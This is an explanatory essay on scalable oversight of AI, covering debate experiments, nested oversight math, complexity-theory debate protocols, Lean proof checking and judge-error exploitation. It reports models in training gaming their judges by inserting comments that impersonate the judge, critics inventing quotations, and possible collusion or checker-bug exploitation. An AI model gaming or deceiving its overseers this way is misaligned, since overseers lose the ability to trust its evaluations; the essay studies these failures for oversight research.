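Below *g*₁ a player can't really play, like a toddler at chess. Above *g*₂ more ability doesn't help, as when two people have both mastered tic-tac-toe. To test this curve, Engels and colleagues had models write programs for a counting game in which each player adds between one and four and whoever reaches 21 wins. The results showed all three stretches of the curve, though the less capable models fitted it less well.

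The slope *m* is the number of points of skill at the game that a player gains from each point of general ability. If the judge's slope is 2, 100 more points of general ability make the judge 200 points better at judging. If it is close to zero, a more capable judge is hardly any better at judging. The heights of the two lines (their intercepts) also matter. If the judge's line is above the AI system's at the same general ability, the rules favour the judge. The slopes and intercepts depend on the protocol, so a developer can try to design one in which the judge's line starts high and rises steeply while the AI system's stays flat.

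### The debate result

The debate game copied the three-round set-up of Kenton and colleagues, with AI models as both debaters and judges. The 13 models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, with an Arena rating of 1103, to ChatGPT-4o, with 1377. On three of the four question sets, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at getting judges to accept the wrong answer. On the fourth, neither skill changed much with capability.

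The middle band in Kenton and colleagues' results left open whether weak judges fail because they are below a fixed level of competence or because they are too far behind the debaters. The flat debater line bears on this question. If the line is exactly flat, the size of the gap doesn't matter in itself. A judge who copes with today's debaters would cope with stronger ones, and accuracy would fall only if the judge were weaker. That is plausible when both sides improve together, since the honest side gains skill too. But the debaters in this test covered a range of only 274 points and followed the rules. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge, or be better at arguing for some positions whether or not they are true.

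"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" uses its fitted lines to estimate that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7% of the time when the final AI system is 400 Elo points more capable than the first judge. At the same gap, it estimates that oversight succeeds 13.5% of the time in Mafia (villagers try to identify a hidden killer), 10.0% in finding backdoors that a model has hidden in code, and 9.4% in a role-play where an AI system tries to escape its monitor.

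Debate's success rate of 51.7% is far higher than the other games' rates but barely better than chance, since a judge who flips a coin gets half of all debates right. A random player almost never wins the other games. The 51.7% figure is also an extrapolation, because no two models in the experiment were 400 points apart, and it rests on only 20 questions from each set. The researchers' online summary, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, gives roughly 1,000 points as the gap at which success falls to about zero. That can't be right for debate, where accuracy levels off at about 50%.

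### Nested oversight

A judge who can't supervise a system far above her may still be able to supervise one slightly above her. That system could then supervise a more capable one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Each step has a smaller gap, but every step has to succeed. If the steps are independent, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. When both slopes are 1, it comes to

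*P* = [1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *G* + *G*/*n*)/400))]^*n*

Here *G* is the gap in general ability between the first judge and the final system, *D* is the final system's rating at the game minus the judge's, and *n* is the number of steps.

If a system tends to beat an overseer of equal general ability, a single step is best, because each extra step mainly adds another chance to fail. The more the game favours the overseer, the more steps are worth taking. In the extreme case, the best plan uses steps of about 174 points.

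This invented example compares a stronger judge with a better protocol. Suppose both slopes are 1 and the final system's general capability is 400 points above the judge's, but the two have equal ratings at the game, so *D* is 0. In a single step, the judge would win half the time. The game strongly favours overseers, because a judge as capable as the final system would beat it 91% of the time.

With two steps, the judge first supervises a system 200 points more capable, and that system then supervises the final one. The overseer is 200 points ahead at the game in both steps and wins each with probability 0.76, so the chance of winning both is about 0.58. Three steps would lower it to 0.56, so two steps are best here.

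Suppose the developer can make one of two improvements. A judge who is 100 points more capable reduces the total gap to 300 points, so each step covers 150 points instead of 200. This raises the overseer's lead at each step from 200 to 250 and overall success to 0.65. Alternatively, a protocol that favours the overseer by 100 points at every step raises each lead from 200 to 300 and overall success to 0.72.

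The better protocol raises success more because every overseer in the chain uses it, so it adds the full 100 points to the lead at each step. The human judge takes part only in the first step, and her extra 100 points help later steps only by narrowing the total gap the chain must cover. In a chain of *n* steps, they add 100/*n* points to each lead. With only one step, the two improvements would help equally, and either would raise success from 0.50 to 0.64.

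The ranking depends on these assumptions:

| | Both slopes 1, two steps | Judge's slope 2, two steps | Judge on the plateau, one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Judge 100 points more capable | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Protocol favours overseer by 100 points | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

When the judge's slope is 2, a stronger judge helps more than a better protocol. Her rating at the game rises by 200 points. The system in the middle of the chain is now 50 points more capable, which makes it a harder opponent, so her lead over it grows by 150. That system is also a better overseer, so its lead over the final system grows by 100. The better protocol adds only 100 points to the lead in each step. The two improvements are about equally valuable when the judge's slope is 1.6.

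A judge on the plateau already judges as well as anyone can under that protocol, so being more capable would not help her. A chain of more capable overseers would not help either, because they would all be on the same plateau. Only a different protocol would raise her chances of success. A judge on the floor benefits from extra ability only if it takes her past *g*₁. We would need to know where people are on this curve before asking how many points cognitive enhancement could add.

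A protocol can also make the judge's slope close to zero by leaving her little to decide. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* includes a theorem about its own protocol, in which two AI systems try to settle their disagreement before the judge gives a verdict. Roughly,

judge accuracy ≈ *T* + *q* × *R*

where *T* is the share of questions on which both systems end up with the right answer, *R* is the share on which they still disagree, and *q* is the judge's chance of choosing correctly between them. Replacing a judge who guesses between the two answers with one who always chooses correctly would raise accuracy by half of *R*, so her ability hardly matters if the systems nearly always end up agreeing.

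### Objections to the model

Chatbot Arena ratings reflect which answers people like, and people may like an answer for its style. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings measure intelligence imperfectly, and suggest this may be why the weaker models fitted the counting-game curve less well. It is also unclear how to apply the ratings to human judges. Among AI models, 100 points is roughly the difference between Llama 3 8B and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, but nobody knows what training or enhancement would make a person 100 points more capable.

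The judge's slope may also be less steady than a straight line suggests. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested AI judges of 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters on the same answers. Only the first increase, to 4 billion, brought a robust gain. Performance may have plateaued after that, or later gains may have been too small to detect. Larger judges were less biased towards long answers and answers in a particular position, but the biases did not disappear.

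Engels and colleagues also acknowledge that real steps may not be independent. In the example, each step succeeds 76% of the time, so the chance that both succeed could be anywhere from 52% to 76%, depending on how often the failures coincide. The chance is higher if failures tend to happen together, because fewer chains then contain a failure.

A more serious problem is that an overseer may miss the same errors as the system it oversees, which would lower its chance of success at each step. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama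 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). In a nested scheme, where each system may help train its successor, an overseer and the system it oversees would probably be more alike than two models from different companies.

The games also end with a clear winner, whereas in practice a developer may not find out that a step has failed. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, examine a plan of this kind in which a first AI agent gathers evidence that a second is safe, the second does the same for a third, and so on. They argue that such a chain could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice, and agents that share training data and weights tend to make related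 errors.

People stay involved throughout that plan, first setting research directions and later evaluating what the agents produce. But the worked example assumes that the human judge drops out after the first step. If she helped at every step, her extra 100 points could add as much as 100 points each time, the same as the better protocol.

### Tests since 2025

*Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) tested a related setup without an adversary, in which one AI model reviewed another's answer and then wrote the final answer. The experiment used 12 models in 48 pairs, on mathematics, general knowledge, code and reasoning. A weaker reviewer often made a stronger model's answers worse, especially when the gap was large. Review did significant harm in 10 of the 13 pairs whose solo accuracy differed by at least 14 points, compared with 12 of the 35 closer pairs.

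The weaker models mostly deferred to the answer they were reviewing. When only the reviewer had answered a question correctly on its own, the final answer was right 17% of the time. Having a selector choose between the two models' independent answers used the same number of model calls and was 2.7 points more accurate than review by the weaker model. But an overseer who only approves or rejects an answer can't spoil it by rewriting it, so the harm from review may not carry over to debate.

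*Trust Functions* (2026) tested a chain in which each trained model taught a larger one, using a filter that learns when to trust the weaker teacher's labels. The chain ran from a model with 0.6 billion parameters to one with 14 billion. The largest model scored 48.2 on a set of strategy games when taught through the chain, and 44.1 when the smallest model taught it directly with the same filter. Without the filter, the chain improved the score by only one point, from 38.1 to 39.1. This supports the idea that several small steps can beat one large step, provided that each student can filter out its teacher's unreliable labels. However, none of these models was trying to mislead its teacher, and nested oversight has to handle models that do.

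A single number also probably can't describe the gap. Elasky and colleagues had two pairs of models with nearly identical gaps in solo performance, and debate helped the judge in only one of them. Carro and colleagues estimated that the gap between debater and judge in their study was largest for human judges and small open models. Debate made the people more accurate but did not help the small models. Engels and colleagues' judges were all AI models, so how judging skill relates to general ability in people is unknown. People could judge better than an AI model of similar general ability, or gain more from each improvement in ability, and either would change the comparison between a stronger judge and a better protocol.

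## What complexity theory says a limited judge can do

Every experiment so far used existing debaters. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they require, lets researchers ask what a weak judge could do with debaters of unlimited ability. But it reduces the human judge to either a procedure that follows fixed rules or a person who only answers small questions.

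### Checking, solving and debating

A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Theorists use this as a rough test of whether a procedure is practical. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time procedure can solve. NP contains those where every "yes" has a proof that a polynomial-time procedure can check, however hard the proof is to find. For example, filling in a giant sudoku may take a very long time, but checking a completed one is quick. PSPACE contains the problems that a procedure can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a turn limit. A program can try every line of play while remembering only the current one, but this takes a very long time because there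 are so many lines.

In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues matched these classes to levels of supervision, with P for tasks that a person can demonstrate and NP for tasks where she can only check the AI system's answer. In a debate between Alice, who speaks first, and Bob, the right answer is "yes" if Alice has some statement that wins before the judge whatever Bob replies. Each further round adds another "Alice has some statement" or "whatever Bob replies" to the condition. By a standard theorem, one can write every PSPACE problem in this form, with a polynomial number of rounds and a polynomial-time check at the end. So for every such problem, there is a polynomial-time judge before whom perfect debaters always produce the right answer.

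Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She must then state how many of them are below 512. If she gives the true figure, 97, she commits herself to 76 in the upper half, which contains only 75, so Bob challenges the upper half. If she inflates the lower figure instead, he challenges the lower half. Alice then has to split the challenged half in the same way. After ten rounds, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For the numbers below 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, they would need 40 rounds.

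This judge only does some addition and one primality check, so a judge who could count primes ten times as fast would reach the same verdicts. A judge who speeds up by any polynomial factor is still a polynomial-time judge, and debate before her still covers exactly PSPACE. This reasoning underlies Irving's hope that, once the judge passes some threshold, only the debaters' ability limits debate. But the reasoning assumes debaters who play perfectly, a judge who makes no mistakes, and a question precise enough for a procedure to settle.

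### The human oracle

Whether a contract clause matches what the client wanted is not a precise question in this sense. Theorists handle such questions with a human oracle, a black box that takes a small question and returns an answer. They treat the whole task as a long computation that queries the oracle at some steps. The correct result is whatever the computation would produce if the oracle answered every query, so in the basic model the oracle is right by definition.

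The main theoretical reason for having two debaters is that the computation in question may consult an oracle, or black box. A theorem shows that a single untrusted AI system could convince a polynomial-time judge of any true claim in PSPACE, and could almost never convince her of a false one. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that this result fails when the computation consults an oracle, while the debate theorem still holds. They object that debate needs two equally able systems, at least one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic.

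Their alternative uses one system and works if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small share of the oracle's answers change. The judge can then check a random sample of the answers. If the result would stay the same with up to 5% of the answers changed, a dishonest system has to falsify more than 5% of them to change it, and 60 random checks would miss every false answer less than 5% of the time. (Their protocol uses other techniques to check the steps that don't involve the oracle.) Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every human answer being right is not very meaningful.

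### Cross-examination and the 43 bits

Debate can be extremely economical with the judge's attention. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits (single yes-or-no symbols) a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. Their main tool is cross-examination. The computation is a long list of elementary steps, each of which combines two earlier bits into a new one by a simple rule such as "and" or "or". The debate then goes as follows:

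1. Alice writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob either accepts her list or gives the number of one step whose result doesn't follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge reads that number, looks up the step's result and two inputs in Alice's list, and checks them against the rule.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, her list has a first wrong entry. Everything that entry depends on is right, so the entry can't follow from its inputs, and Bob can point to it. If her whole list is right, any step he picks will pass the check.

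To name one step among *s*, Bob needs log₂(*s*) bits, and the judge reads three more from Alice's list:

bits read = log₂(*s*) + 3

For a computation of 2⁴⁰ steps, the judge reads 43 bits. Doubling the length of the computation adds one bit.

The same trick shortens other debates, because Alice can write out the judge's own reasoning and Bob can point to an error in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that, for every problem an efficient debate can decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. They estimate about 20 bits for a question a million bits long. This estimate is better read as a minimum, because they prove that no judge can manage with fewer if the answer depends on every bit of the question. If the judge's own reasoning would take a million squared steps, the formula again gives 43 bits. Letting the judge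 choose at random what to read, and be wrong up to a third of the time, lowers the minimum by at most three bits.

### Reliability against power

The theorem assumes that the judge reads every bit correctly. Suppose instead that she misreads each bit with some small probability, independently of the others, and that a single misreading can spoil the verdict. The chance that she reads everything correctly is then:

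| Steps in the computation | Bits read | Each bit 99% reliable | Each bit 99.9% reliable | 99% reliable, best of three readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 23 | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) | 43 | 65% | 96% | 99% |
| 2⁸⁰ | 83 | 43% | 92% | 98% |

A judge who could read ten times as many bits would do no better, because she only needs to read 43. Cutting her error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises her chance of reading them all correctly from 65% to 96%. In this model, a judge's reliability matters far more than the ability to read more bits. The protocol can also provide much of that reliability by having a judge with a 1% error rate read each bit three times and go with the majority. This corrects random slips, but not systematic errors, where she misreads the same bit the same way every time.

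The conclusion depends on Bob always finding the faulty step and on someone being able to write out the whole task in steps the judge can check. When the judge is a person, a step might be deciding whether a study has a serious flaw, which is much harder than reading a bit. A more intelligent or better-informed judge might then be able to check steps that others can't. She might also be able to check larger steps, but that hardly matters in this model. If she could take ten steps at a time, the computation would be a tenth as long, but she would read only three or four fewer bits.

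### Errors that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They fixed several problems with the rules, but a dishonest debater could still often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call these obfuscated arguments.

They illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors besides itself. The honest debater says that it does, because it fails a reliable test for primes. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no such factor below X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing something about the factors, which are far too hard for her to find. If she guesses a range, the dishonest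 debater splits it again. Every claim the judge checks will almost certainly look true.

A judge could learn to distrust this argument, since finding factors is known to be harder than testing for primes. Judges had no such clue with the physics arguments. Barnes and Christiano describe how to build arguments of that kind. The dishonest debater picks a relevant sub-claim that would probably be true if his answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues that it supports his answer, then defends it with another sub-claim chosen the same way, and so on. If his answer is wrong, the chance that ten such sub-claims are all true is about one in a thousand, assuming they are independent. His argument therefore almost certainly contains a false claim, but neither he nor his opponent knows which one.

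This breaks the assumption behind the result about 43 bits. The theorems assume the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob could always find the error. If the debaters have limited computing power, as real AI systems do, then according to Barnes and Christiano the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could have verified in full.

A more intelligent judge might make shorter arguments possible, though she would not find an error that far more capable debaters can't find. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert's concepts often make the argument for an answer short, while an explanation that a layperson can check step by step may be enormously long. If the judge shares more of the expert's concepts, the argument has fewer steps in which to hide an error.

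Their work also shows how reliable a human judge would have to be. In one honest argument about physics, the two sides' largest disagreement on any single point was about 100% versus 96%. To favour the honest debater on such points, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable. The New York judges fell well short of that standard even when they felt almost certain.

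### Writing out the whole argument

One way to avoid obfuscation is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob then points to one step, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that this kind of debate can work even if the honest debater has only polynomial computing power and the dishonest one has no limit.

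People often disagree, so the researchers also considered an oracle that answers at random with fixed probabilities. Their example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and claims that 75% of people would agree it has a serious flaw. Bob objects, and human raters vote on that study alone. If the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%, Alice wins.

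The number of judgments needed for this version grows as *K*², where *K* measures how much the final answer can change if every oracle probability shifts slightly. The number doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, the one disputed step takes about 20 million human answers when *K* is 1, because the raters must collectively detect a misstatement of less than a fifth of a percentage point. A version of the proof that the researchers checked by computer uses different constants, and presumably someone could reduce them a great deal.

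The judge answers only narrow questions during training and never has to understand the whole argument. After training, developers would trust Alice's answer unless Bob objected. But the method fails if Alice can't write out a version of the argument that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's own reasoning can be short while the version a person could check is too long for the system to produce. A stronger judge may be able to check a shorter version. Like Barnes and Christiano's point about experts, this gives a judge's ability a role that the theorem about 43 bits leaves out.

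### Making the accuser prove the doubt unreasonable

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules under which Alice doesn't have to write out everything. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim on which she thinks his probability is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that sub-claim in turn. The process repeats, and the judge decides only the last, smallest claim.

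Suppose one of Alice's ten sub-claims is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't identify any probability that is far off, so she gains almost nothing. Under the old rules, Bob would have had to guess which sub-claim was false, and would usually have lost.

However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by slightly doubting every sub-claim. The protocol therefore reliably rewards an honest Alice only if she can find a stable argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the sub-claims have a limited effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ (rho), which is lower for more stable arguments. If a conclusion depends on what most studies found, and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is 4. Overturning the conclusion would take errors in a quarter of the supporting studies. A mathematical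 proof is highly unstable in this sense, because it fails if any step fails. The researchers suggest that debaters could give computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use this protocol for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge's verdict may be wrong on any particular one. It also requires Bob to use more computing power than Alice, by a factor that rises steeply with the number of sub-claims. With ten sub-claims at each step, the bound includes a factor of about a billion, so the theorem is only useful when Alice splits each claim into a few parts. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of the paper's 2025 version.

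### The best possible protocol for a black-box judge

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob first checks whether her argument is too sensitive, meaning that its ρ is above an agreed limit. If it is, Alice loses. Otherwise he picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues on it. After an agreed number of levels, *d*, the judge decides a single small claim.

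Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published studies support her conclusion, but most don't. At least 17 of the 66 must then be misreported, so if Bob picks one of them at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding a misreported study. If she had said that 50 of the 99 supported it, a single error could overturn her conclusion, so Bob would object and she would lose, even if she were right.

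At each level, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim, so a dishonest Alice loses a single run with probability at least

1 / ρ^*d*

Bob never has to work out which sub-claim is false, so obfuscation doesn't help Alice. Unlike the prover-estimator protocol, this one works on each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But if ρ is 4 and there are five levels, Alice may lose only one run in 1,024, so the developer has to run the debate thousands of times to be confident of catching her. That is still far fewer than the 9.5 billion small claims in a full tree with 99 branches at each of five levels.

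Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on such an argument if it treats human judgment as a black box and the small claims all differ. In this example, any protocol would need more than 900 human answers to be right at least 95% of the time. Further progress would require opening the black box, for instance by using some knowledge of how people reach their judgments, but Li and colleagues doubt that the usual techniques for this would work on people.

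This result leaves more room for a stronger judge than the earlier models did. The number of levels depends on how small a claim has to be before she can settle it. If she can settle claims one level higher up, *d* falls from 5 to 4 and the runs needed fall by a factor of 4. Her slips also matter much more. An honest Alice loses whenever the judge wrongly rejects a true claim. If the judge slips 1% of the time, an honest Alice loses 1% of runs and a dishonest one may lose only 1.1%. Here is roughly how many runs a developer would need to have an 80% chance of catching a dishonest Alice, while wrongly accusing an honest one no more than 5% of the time:

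| Judge | Settles claims after five levels | Settles claims after four levels |
|---|---|---|
| Never slips | 1,650 | 410 |
| Slips 1% of the time | 69,000 | 4,700 |
| Slips 1% of the time, majority of three judges | 3,600 | 620 |

These figures assume that slips are random and that the developer knows exactly how often they occur. Reliability helps most for the judge who needs five levels, since removing her slips cuts the number of runs by a factor of about 40. But settling claims one level higher cuts it by a factor of 15, a much larger gain than extra ability brought in the 43-bit model. A majority of three ordinary judges does slightly better than a single judge with that extra ability, though it uses three human answers per run. The extra ability is also considerable, because a judge who skips a level has to settle unaided a claim that others would need to split into as many as 99 parts.

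### A judge that understands nothing

If a claim has a precise formal statement, the judge can be a small computer program. For example, people and AI systems write mathematical proofs in a language called Lean, and a program called the kernel checks only whether each step follows from the rules. The kernel has no insight into mathematics and can't tell an important idea from a trivial one.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the AI model Claude. The 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge did not publish them.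 Within a day, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. On the day of the release, a colleague posted a 940-page human-written draft proof by Alessandro Masullo. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

This is closer to NP than to debate. Alice provides a complete proof, and the judge is a computer that can read all of it quickly and cheaply, so no opponent is needed to point out errors. A very simple judge can therefore certify work that no person has yet understood, as long as the judge always applies its rules correctly.

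Even the kernel isn't perfectly reliable. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had not seen one do this unless asked. The community collected more independent checkers, 36 by December, and built checkers that come with proofs of their own correctness. Breitner wrote one of these, which the community used on the Riemann hypothesis. Two checkers written by different people are less likely to share a bug, and independent judges help for the same reason.

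All of these checks could succeed on a proof of the wrong theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore also covers whether the formal statement is right and whether the code proves exactly that statement. The communities used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version. No tool could confirm that Mathlib's version means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so people had to judge that. Their task was easier because Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described the formal statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully. Alpöge also claimed a proof of a more general hypothesis, which the certificate doesn't cover.

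For the Riemann hypothesis, the human part was to check a short statement and the definitions behind it, which specialists could do slowly and together before any proof existed. That part would be much harder for a claim such as "this AI system will not mislead its users". Someone would first have to write a formal statement that captures what people mean by the claim, and no checker would detect a gap in that statement.

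## Systematic judge errors and training that exploits them

Taking the majority of three readings corrects a judge's random errors but not her systematic ones. If the traveller choosing between Alaska and Bali believes any web page with a government crest, she will accept a forged passport notice every time she reads it.

In the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a small Gemini model judged every mathematics solution eight times, and the reward was the average of the judge's votes. Averaging removed much of the random noise, but when no critic was present, the model in training still learned to get wrong solutions approved. This is judge hacking, winning a judge's approval by exploiting its systematic errors instead of being right.

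### How training changes a judge's error rate

A judge's error rate depends on the solutions it has to judge, and training changes those solutions. Suppose an AI judge marks solutions perfectly except that it approves any solution containing a note that another judge has already checked it. Before training, one solution in a thousand contains such a note, so a test of the judge would find an error rate of at most 0.1%. But solutions with the note always earn full reward, so training makes the note more common. Once every solution contains it, the same judge approves every solution, right or wrong.

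Something close to this happened in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Without a critic, the model began inserting comments impersonating the judge. It did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's own evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Tricks like this spread quickly because they work on almost any question. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model could learn to use a trick everywhere from even a few questions on which it works.

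Nobody has run training of this length against human judges. Liu and colleagues did something slightly similar. They kept only the rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, and these debates also swayed human judges.

### Giving one debater an error allowance

In 2025 Geoffrey Irving, writing for UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, proposed a way for debate to tolerate some systematic errors. He assumes that people answer few questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. If μ (mu) is a probability distribution over questions, the assumption is

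probability that the human oracle is wrong on a question drawn from μ ≤ ε

where ε (epsilon) is a small fraction such as 1%.

Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Under the new rule, Bob chooses a set of questions on which he may replace the human's answer with any answer he likes. The set may cover at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.

If Alice's statement is false and her argument relies on the human's mistakes, Bob can put exactly those mistakes in his set and correct them, because the assumption guarantees that they fit. But he can also use the set to change correct answers, so Alice wins only if her argument holds whichever answers he changes. Irving's result applies to debaters with unlimited computing power. He thinks something similar may hold for limited ones, but he isn't confident.

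Bob could never write out his set, because it ranges over every possible question. Irving therefore suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever the debate reaches a question for the human, Cliff says whether to reject her answer, and the developer then resets him so that he can't adjust to earlier questions. The developer checks that Cliff stays within the allowance by sampling questions from μ. If ε is 1% and Cliff rejects no answers to 300 sampled questions, the developer can be fairly confident, because a Cliff who rejected more than 1% would pass that test less than 5% of the time. However, Cliff has to work out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard.

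### Ordinary questions and the debaters' questions

Irving points out that μ could be the natural distribution of questions people normally receive, or the very different induced distribution of questions that trained debaters end up putting to the judge.

If one ordinary question in 5,000 is about passport rules, a judge could get 99% of ordinary questions right and still be wrong about passports every time. A debate about a traveller's holiday may consist almost entirely of passport questions, in which case her 99% accuracy would not predict how well she judges it.

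If ε is 1% of ordinary questions, Bob's allowance covers every passport question. He can correct all of the traveller's mistakes about passports, but he can also overrule all of her correct answers, so an honest Alice can't win with any argument that rests on passport rules. If ε is instead 1% of the questions in the debates, Bob can overrule very few of them and Alice has a much better chance. But the developer must then assume that the judge is right on 99% of those questions, even though the debaters may have chosen some because she gets them wrong.

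The developer can learn the induced distribution by watching the trained debaters, while the natural distribution may be unknown. For both distributions, the bound on errors remains an assumption.

### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, asked in the comments on Irving's post how anyone could decide what ε should be. Many of the questions that matter have no known answers, so we can't count the human's mistakes on them in an experiment.

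Irving replied that people sometimes answer more accurately with more resources, such as a team with more expertise and more time. A developer who knows μ could use those answers to learn something about ε, though Irving admits that knowing μ is hard. He also suggested raising ε until it starts to prevent useful work and then lowering it slightly. He conceded that this "isn't amazing". It protects against as much judge error as useful work allows, but the judge's real error rate may be higher than the chosen ε.

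Dai also asked which arguments would still work given Bob's allowance. He imagined replacing the human with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any program will eventually stop. Alice wants to show that a particular program stops, but she can't prove it herself. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of questions about all possible programs, so Bob can overrule the oracle's answers to all of them. Alice therefore loses even though the oracle never makes a mistake.

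Dai wasn't sure how relevant this was. His argument also assumes that Bob chooses his set after seeing the question. If Bob had to choose earlier, he couldn't aim at Alice's argument, and he would need to know all of the judge's errors in advance, not just those that matter in one debate.

### What a stronger judge would change

In Irving's model, a stronger judge is one who allows a smaller ε. Suppose Alice has 21 pieces of evidence for a conclusion and needs 11 of them to stand. Each depends on a different kind of question that makes up 0.2% of μ. To defeat her, Bob has to overrule 11 pieces, which takes 2.2% of μ. If ε is 3%, he can do this even if Alice is right. If a better judge allows ε to be 1%, he can overrule only five pieces and Alice wins. But if the whole argument depends on one piece, ε has to be below 0.2%, which would be hard for any judge to achieve.

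A stronger judge would still have blind spots unknown to her and the developer, since she would correct any she knew about. Debaters in training will look for them. Halving the number of blind spots might not halve the damage, because debaters could steer every debate towards one that remains.

Irving's first reply suggests another use for an exceptional judge. She could spend a long time on a sample of questions that ordinary judges have already answered, to estimate the ordinary judges' ε and find some of their errors. The developer could then retrain those judges or stop giving them the kinds of questions they get wrong. This check would miss any errors that she shares with them.

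### Debate as training against a weak judge

Kenton and colleagues' judge solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own, and the model it supervised soon did better. Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between a model trained on this judge's verdicts alone and one trained on the true answers.

In absolute terms this is only two points, from four training runs with a critic and three without. The more useful result is that accuracy with a critic stayed near its peak as training continued. A developer who lacks the true answers can't see when accuracy peaks, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

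Some simpler protocol changes made matters worse. When the judge compared two solutions instead of grading one, the model learned to exploit the judge faster. When the model had to write its work in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

The critic was not especially honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But its reward was one minus the solver's, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of problems.

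When the judge was weakened so that it could not reason before answering and had to write fewer than fifty words, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the normal judge's level. The weakened judge started out less reliable than the normal judge, but its reliability declined at a similar rate, and the researchers suggest that the rate may matter more than the starting point.

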